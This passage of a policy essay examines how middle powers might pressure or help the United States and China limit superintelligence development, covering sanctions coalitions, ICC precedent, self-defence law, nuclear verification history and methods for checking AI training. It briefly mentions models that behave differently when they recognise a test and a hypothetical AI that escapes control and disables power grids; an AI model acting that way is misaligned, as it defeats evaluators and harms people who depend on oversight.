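| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Philippines | 33% | 21% | Passes without India |
| United States and China | 43% | 21% | Would pass by themselves |

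Together, the EU and India pass both thresholds, but they clear the one for GDP by only one percentage point and would fail without Spain. To replace India, the rich economies in the table would need about five other populous countries. Rich and poor states would therefore have to work together to meet both thresholds. This would make the coalition look less exclusively Western, but India would presumably want something in return, such as computing power or technology.

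No single holdout could block the agreement, unlike the imagined ban signed by 100 states. But the threshold measures wealth and population, not control over AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, argues that a halt can succeed without every country if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access. The EU and India would meet the threshold together without having that control. They would have ASML's lithography machines, but not Taiwan's chip factories or South Korea's memory chips.

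### Whether members would pay

The United States and China bought about 29 percent of the EU's goods exports in 2024. The EU would lose those sales if both countries kept racing and it imposed the final penalty on both. EU sanctions also need the agreement of all 27 member governments, so the most exposed country could block them.

The agreement would start to hurt its own members as soon as it took effect, before anyone had built anything catastrophic. Import restrictions would cut their companies off from American and Chinese AI services, and hospitals and banks would have to switch to weaker models because of a danger that many of their managers doubted.

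The drafters accept that the plan needs leaders who sincerely believe that superintelligence threatens their country's existence. There is little sign of this yet. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 16 countries, including Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, joined the United States in endorsing an initiative to use "Super Intelligence" to speed up scientific discovery and give researchers more computing power. A government preparing to embargo American AI would be unlikely to endorse this initiative, although it does not commit countries to building AI that exceeds human abilities.

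Sanctions on Russia also suggest that members should expect a long and expensive campaign. Russia produced about 2 percent of world GDP before 2022, and countries with more than half of world GDP imposed sanctions on it after it invaded Ukraine, but the war was still continuing four years later. The US economy alone is more than ten times the size of Russia's, and the members would be sanctioning a country that supplies their technology and, for many of them, their defence.

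### How the United States treated members of an international court

A superpower would probably approach the coalition's members one at a time. It could offer India cheaper chips, then threaten South Korea's defence guarantee. The drafters acknowledge that their first version does not deal with this, and suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect. These would help hold the coalition together but would also discourage cautious governments from joining.

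Brookings expects the United States to use its security relationships to discourage even a middle-power project much milder than threatening sanctions. It suggests preparing with stockpiles, more varied suppliers and software that can move between cloud providers. GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports that Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, argued in July 2026 that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment.

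The International Criminal Court (ICC) provides a historical test of American pressure. The court tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity when national courts do not. In August 2002, a month after the court began work, the United States passed a law that barred military aid to most of the court's members. NATO countries and some other allies were exempt, and the president could waive the ban for any country that promised not to hand Americans over to the court.

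In July 2003 the United States suspended military aid to 35 countries. Colombia made the promise that September, but Brazil, Kenya and South Africa refused. About 100 governments eventually signed, many of them members of the court. The campaign hurt American interests. In 2006 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice compared the aid cuts to "shooting ourselves in the foot". Congress had repealed the restrictions on military aid by 2008. No country left the court in those years.

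The pressure failed to break up the court but got many members to exempt Americans. The same could happen to an AI coalition. The United States might let India stay in the agreement in return for a private promise never to restrict American data centres there. The coalition would still represent 23 percent of the world's population but would lose much of its effect.

The current campaign is harsher. It is based on an executive order of February 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026). By late August 2026 the United States had sanctioned nine of the International Criminal Court's 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors, the former prosecutor and a staff lawyer, according to the court's statement *The ICC Strongly Rejects New US Sanctions Designations* (2026). Three of the judges are suing the US government, according to MLex's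 *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

On 9 October the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. Lee (2026) reports in *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* that the order blocks any assets the court has in the United States and gives American companies and individuals six months to end their business with it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he expected allies to join in, and that otherwise the United States would dismantle the court "piece by piece". The court says it will carry on. It had 125 member states in July (*Rubio Vows to Dismantle the ICC Brick by Brick*, 2026), but it is too early to know how well its members will protect it, because the six months do not end until April 2027.

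We would expect the United States to react more strongly to the AI agreement than to the ICC, because the agreement could require members to impose an embargo and would threaten the country's largest industry. The ICC's members have not had to embargo anyone, and the court threatens only a few American officials and soldiers. The agreement's inspectors would be obvious targets for retaliation, so the coalition would need to arrange banking, email and cloud services for them outside American control before it imposed any penalty.

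Members' own companies might also obey Washington. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, EU law forbade European firms to comply, but Total and many others left Iran anyway.

### Whether sanctions would work in time

The drafters say the plan depends critically on timing. Diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough if the coalition forms early. But once a superpower believes superintelligence is close, it might accept even complete isolation for a year or two in exchange for a chance of permanent victory.

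A rough timetable suggests that delay is a serious problem. The landmine treaty took 29 months from Axworthy's invitation to entry into force. If talks on an AI agreement started in January 2027 and went equally fast, it would take effect in June 2029. Chip supplies would then take about a year to fall, as with a Dutch suspension, so the superpowers would first feel the sanctions in mid-2030. Independent experts cited by Scher and colleagues give median dates between 2028 and 2033 for AI automating its own research. On the earlier dates the sanctions would come too late, and even on the later ones the superpowers could keep using the chips they already had.

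The coalition could save time by publishing its penalties before it reached the threshold. For example, ten governments could announce in 2027 that they would stop licensing chipmaking machines for any buyer supplying an uninspected project, starting on the day the agreement took effect. Chipmakers would then have a reason to start lobbying for inspections immediately, but also to look for other suppliers.

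### Self-defence under the UN Charter

States can impose trade sanctions without invoking a right of self-defence, but they would need that right to justify attacking a data centre. The UN Charter generally prohibits states from using force against each other. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI model is not an armed attack in any usual sense.

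Many governments accept that a state may also act in self-defence just before an attack. The traditional test comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces from Canada destroyed a rebel supply ship in American territory. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Using force against a research project that might produce something dangerous in a year would fail that test. Even if the coalition had already tried every lesser penalty, that would not show that an attack was about to happen.

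The closest precedent, Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, is discouraging. Israel argued that waiting would have been too dangerous, but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, with the United States voting in favour.

A treaty cannot make force lawful by declaring AI research equivalent to an attack, because it would not bind non-members and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The Security Council could authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto that. We think AI could plausibly count as an attack only in a narrower case, such as a system that had escaped control and was already disabling other countries' power grids.

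*Article XII*, part of an earlier treaty text linked to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also invokes Article 51 for pre-emptive action against superintelligence. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers will use cyberattacks or even missiles against a rival's AI project. But a middle power that bombed a data centre in Texas would face bigger problems than justifying the attack legally.

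### Putting Washington and Beijing in charge

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement instead starts with the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing executive council. They could later admit states with significant power or leverage over AI to the council. Other countries could join the agreement but would not necessarily have a seat on it.

The draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and small companies. It would also restrict research that could make smaller training runs dangerous, though people could keep using existing AI systems.

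Scher and colleagues argue that neither superpower can solve the problem alone. They estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. They expect most countries to join the pause because of the two powers' influence, with access to permitted AI as a reward and sanctions for those that refuse.

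This draft also allows for force, since its enforcement measures include disrupting superintelligence projects if needed. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance between former rivals. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that the first article is modelled on the NPT. The agreement also resembles the NPT in that most of the world would again accept a rule that two superpowers had designed and would enforce.

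The main weakness is in getting governments to agree in the first place. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and that the United States would lose its lead under it. A milder plan has the same weakness. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July report proposing that the two countries agree on a "verified slowdown", which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. The middle-power draft at least explains how someone might pressure governments that do not want to stop, even if the pressure would probably fail.

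### A closing window

Both drafts assume that governments can still find and control the chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also worked on the Scher draft, identifies 15 ways they could lose that ability and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. These five are more efficient algorithms, new methods of building AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can survive without human help.

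Delay matters because training is becoming more efficient. Estimates that Barnett cites suggest that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today, developers could train it within the Scher draft's limit of 10^24 about four years from now at the slower rate, or just over one year from now at the faster rate.

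Once someone has trained such a model, a ban on training is no longer enough. Training may take 10,000 chips or more, but a few chips can run the finished model. Its owner could delete it, but might not be able to prove to other governments that no copies remained. Barnett thinks nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so governments should act early. This is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't establish how much they should spend.

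The three proposals differ most in who they think can stop whom.

| Proposal | Who would do the stopping | Whom they would stop | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-power agreement | A coalition with 20% of world GDP and population | The United States, China and anyone else | A superpower fears isolation more than losing the race |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Each other, then everyone else | Both fear superintelligence enough to accept inspections |
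| Barnett | Major governments, led by the same two | Their own developers, then those abroad | Chips stay traceable until governments decide to act |

The middle-power agreement could make Barnett's plan harder to carry out. Barnett assumes that the United States and China could each bring their allies into a deal, and warns that this would break down if more countries stopped aligning with either. An independent coalition would contribute to that shift away from the two superpowers. Its embargo would also encourage both of them to build their own chip supply chains, whereas Barnett wants production to stay concentrated because a few factories are easier to monitor.

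Middle powers could make some of Barnett's preparations without threats or a superpower's consent. They could record where large stocks of AI chips are, act against smuggling and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips. The EU and India could begin with a shared register of every site holding more than 1,000 advanced AI chips. The register would show where the chips are, unlike the customer reports that the Dutch could demand from chipmakers.

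## Brokering and checking an agreement between the United States and China

Small and middle powers may be able to help the United States and China agree to limit AI, even if they cannot force the two to stop racing. Each rival might accept a limit if it could be sure the other was keeping to it, but neither wants to open its laboratories to the other. Other governments can work out in advance how to check compliance, and offer to do some of the checking themselves. Small and middle powers have tried this with nuclear weapons, and the results have varied widely.

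### A seismic network built before its treaty

In the 1970s the main technical objection to a ban on nuclear tests was that a country might explode a small bomb underground and pass off the tremor as an earthquake. Experts met in Geneva in July 1973 to discuss the problem. According to Console's *The GSE Story*, two young Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided afterwards that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete, and they wanted a standing group with a mandate from governments. Sweden submitted two working papers on monitoring a test ban to the disarmament conference in March 1976, and the conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July, according to Console.

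The group's job was to design a system for sharing seismic readings, not to judge whether the system was good enough for a test ban. This kept the main political argument out of the group's work. American and Soviet scientists could therefore keep working together after their governments stopped negotiating a ban in 1980. The group's third report, which Dahlman sent to the Conference on Disarmament in 1984, had unanimous support when relations between the superpowers were very poor.

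The experts also tested their design in three trials. In late 1984, 37 countries exchanged summaries of their readings over a network that weather services used. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings of ground movement, which are much better for telling an explosion from an earthquake. In the third trial, which began in January 1995, participants sent their data to a single centre near Washington.

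The negotiators of the 1996 test ban based its seismic monitoring on this work. The full network, which also detects sound waves and samples the air for radioactive particles, has about 300 stations. Six are in Norway, according to NORSAR (2025), the institute that runs them. The network detected all six North Korean tests.

The work took twenty years, but the great powers used what the group built, and the United States hosted the data centre for the last trial. The group asked neither side to change its policy, which probably helped. American and Soviet scientists had worked on the system and knew its limits, and every country could examine the data, so none had to rely on Sweden's assurances.

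### The six nations' offer

In May 1984 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania jointly called on the nuclear powers to stop testing and building nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suspended Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that nobody could verify a halt. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that unilateral steps of this kind typically have no cooperative monitoring. The six nations offered to provide such monitoring.

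They made the offer in a letter to both superpowers before the Geneva summit of November 1985. Tim Renton, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that even with this help a halt would probably not be adequately verifiable, though he thought third parties could have a role in checking a permanent ban (Hansard, 1985). The six leaders met in Mexico in August 1986 and issued the *Declaración de México* on the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing. A separate paper proposed that experts from the six countries run temporary stations at the American and Soviet test sites for an initial year and give both superpowers all the data.

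The Soviet Union accepted the idea in principle, but the United States preferred to deal with Moscow directly. In March 1986 Reagan had invited Soviet scientists to Nevada to examine CORRTEX, an American method of measuring an explosion's size with a cable buried near the bomb, and to monitor an American test (Reagan Library, 1986). In return for effective verification, he would move towards ratifying two older treaties that limited the size of explosions. In their August letter, the *Mensaje de los Jefes de Estado y de Gobierno*, the six leaders thanked him for these "detailed and concrete" ideas, although he had not offered the end to testing that they had asked for.

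The superpowers measured each other's explosions in 1988 and ratified the two treaties in 1990. The six kept trying, and in January 1988 they proposed that the United Nations monitor a ban, which Sweden's prime minister, Ingvar Carlsson, said could guarantee a fair system, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Disarmament call*. Neither superpower took up the proposal. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, had more success in the summer of 1986, when the Soviet Union let seismologists working with the group put instruments near the main Soviet test site.

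The six had answered Washington's public objection, but Washington also wanted to keep testing its weapons, and no offer of monitors could change that.

### Checking a warhead with a red or green light

From 2007, Britain and Norway worked on how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that a warhead had been dismantled without learning how to build one. The NPT forbids Britain to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, so it could not let Norwegian inspectors look inside the warhead.

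In their first big exercise, in Norway in 2009, the two countries swapped roles. Norway played an imaginary nuclear power called Torland, and British experts played inspectors from a non-nuclear country called Luvania. The inspectors followed a mock weapon, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, through each stage of dismantling. They used seals, cameras and radiation readings to check that nobody had replaced it. In Britain in 2010, the partners practised escorting foreign inspectors around a sensitive site.

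They also developed an "information barrier", a radiation detector in a closed box. It shows a green light if an object contains weapons-grade plutonium and a red light if it does not, and displays nothing else. The partners designed it together so that the host could be sure it wasn't secretly recording the details, and the inspectors could be sure the host hadn't rigged it to show green. A further safeguard is to make several identical boxes and let the inspectors pick one at random to take home and dismantle.

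The exercises did not settle how to prove that the object to be dismantled is a real warhead. A dishonest government could put plutonium in a dummy and keep the weapon. The United States and Sweden later joined the work, and the four countries ran another exercise at a British air base in 2017. No nuclear power is known to have used these methods to prove to other countries that it dismantled real warheads, and no treaty has yet required one to do so.

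### What outsiders could check in AI

The seismic group worked with a signal that instruments could detect thousands of kilometres away. Satellites can detect the heat from a large data centre, but most of what an AI treaty would restrict happens inside the chips, where satellites cannot detect it.

| What to check | What the checkers would need | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Sales records, serial numbers and visits to data centres | Finding smuggled chips and secret sites, including those with Chinese-made chips |
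| Power use | Satellite images and a meter on the main supply | Telling training from other work |
| Large training runs | Records, data, code and copies of the model saved along the way | Protecting secrets, and finding runs split among many sites |
| Dangerous abilities | The model without its safeguards, and experts who can get the most out of it | Models that behave differently when they recognise a test |

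A power meter is mainly useful for checking the number of chips. An Nvidia H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. If a company declared 60,000 chips and the meter showed 140 megawatts, inspectors would have good reason to look for another 40,000.

Enforcing a low limit on training requires equipment that records continuously. Neither a meter nor occasional visits would be enough to check what the chips were training. At typical efficiency, 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month, and one of 10^24, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in about seven hours. An inspector who came once a month would almost certainly miss the shorter run.

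In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training itself. Chips would save copies of the model at intervals, and the developer would keep a full record of how it got from each copy to the next. Inspectors would repeat some of the steps between copies and see whether they got the same copy. If the developer had falsified 5 percent of the steps, repeating 60 steps chosen at random would catch it about 95 percent of the time. However, the inspectors would need the developer's data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets.

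A sealed computer, similar to the British-Norwegian box, might help by repeating the training steps and reporting only "pass" or "fail". Nobody has yet built one that both governments would trust. It would need advanced chips, probably American ones, which China might not trust. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip it sold to China, though Nvidia denied that there were any. Chinese chips would raise the same concern in the United States.

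Testing a finished model is easier to arrange, because companies already let outsiders do it. A digital fingerprint of the weights could later confirm that the company had released the model that outsiders had tested. As with the dummy warhead, though, it could not rule out that the company had a stronger model elsewhere.

### The institutes and researchers who could do it

Several governments already have teams that test advanced models. In November 2024 Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, but not China, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

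The network's first joint test, in 2024, used one of Meta's Llama models, partly to learn how small differences in method change the results. A second compared models' behaviour in ten languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili. A third, in 2025, covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity in AI agents. A treaty would depend on this kind of work. If a rule prohibited any model that scored above 50 on a test of biological weapons knowledge, and American testers gave a Chinese model 54 while Chinese testers gave it 47, the two governments would have a dispute and no way to settle it.

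A neutral laboratory might help check an agreement. In September 2025 the American institute reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less secure than American ones. Chinese officials could easily dismiss that as advertising, but they would have found the same result from Singapore harder to dismiss.

In April 2025 Singapore hosted more than 100 scientists from 11 countries, including the United States and China, who wrote the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The Consensus divides research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems after release. It also identifies subjects on which competitors could gain by sharing results, as rival aircraft makers do with safety data. It binds no government, and research priorities are much easier to agree on than prohibitions. But it gives scientists from both countries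 a shared list of problems to start on, including verification.

Some private money is also available. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that closed on 23 October 2026, offers about $10 million for work on how middle powers can make AI safer. It suggests these countries could act as independent evaluators and as neutral parties who verify agreements. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. This money could pay for prototypes and small trials, but not for an inspectorate. By comparison, the organisation that runs the test-ban network spends about $130 million a year.

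### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But the Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), still calls it AI.

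More practically, nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American bank, Washington might want a call within the hour, while Beijing might wait until it knew whether the agent was Chinese. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites analysts who still thought the summit's working groups were important because they could stop disputes from escalating.

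On 10 November, before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue was due to take place that month, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session.

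The accounts of Shenzhen differ more. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader understanding, but neither government has published a list of guardrails. Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

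Even Bessent's version is ambiguous. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. If a general approved an attack and a swarm of drones then picked its own targets for six hours, that would break the first rule but not the second. A third country could usefully circulate a one-page text with both versions and ask each government which one it had accepted.

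The two countries are still competing hard. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

### Whether the two need anyone else

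The presidents have met three times this year and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, so they don't need an intermediary to bring them together. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking to each other. An intermediary could even hinder direct talks during an emergency. Reagan's response to the six nations also suggests that a great power will choose a direct deal when it can get one.

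Direct inspection is harder to arrange than direct talks, but countries that distrust each other can still agree to it. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors kept watch outside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and their counterparts did the same in Utah. Those inspectors mainly checked what left the factories, whereas an AI inspector might see and remember code worth billions of dollars to a competitor.

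Inspectors from a third country would help only if both governments trusted them to keep secrets. China might assume that British or Norwegian inspectors would report to Washington. The United States might worry that Chinese spies could infiltrate a small country's inspection team more easily than American laboratories. Washington could also pressure inspectors it disliked, as it has pressured judges of the International Criminal Court. Mixed teams, with members from both powers and a chair from elsewhere, seem more realistic than purely neutral ones. The sealed computer would be better than any inspector for the most sensitive checks, if someone could make it work.

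Middle powers will therefore probably contribute more by doing technical work that neither great power has asked for than by mediating. They should start before they are invited, because the seismic group took eight years to reach its first full trial and there may be less time for AI. They also have their own data centres to practise on.

Singapore, Norway and Brazil could each offer a data centre for a six-month trial. The operators would declare their chips and training runs, while the organisers secretly arranged ten undeclared runs. Teams that included American and Chinese scientists would then try to find those ten from meters and records, without seeing any customer's code. Finding nine would give both governments a method worth discussing, and if the teams found only three, the scientists could start fixing the method before any treaty relied on it.
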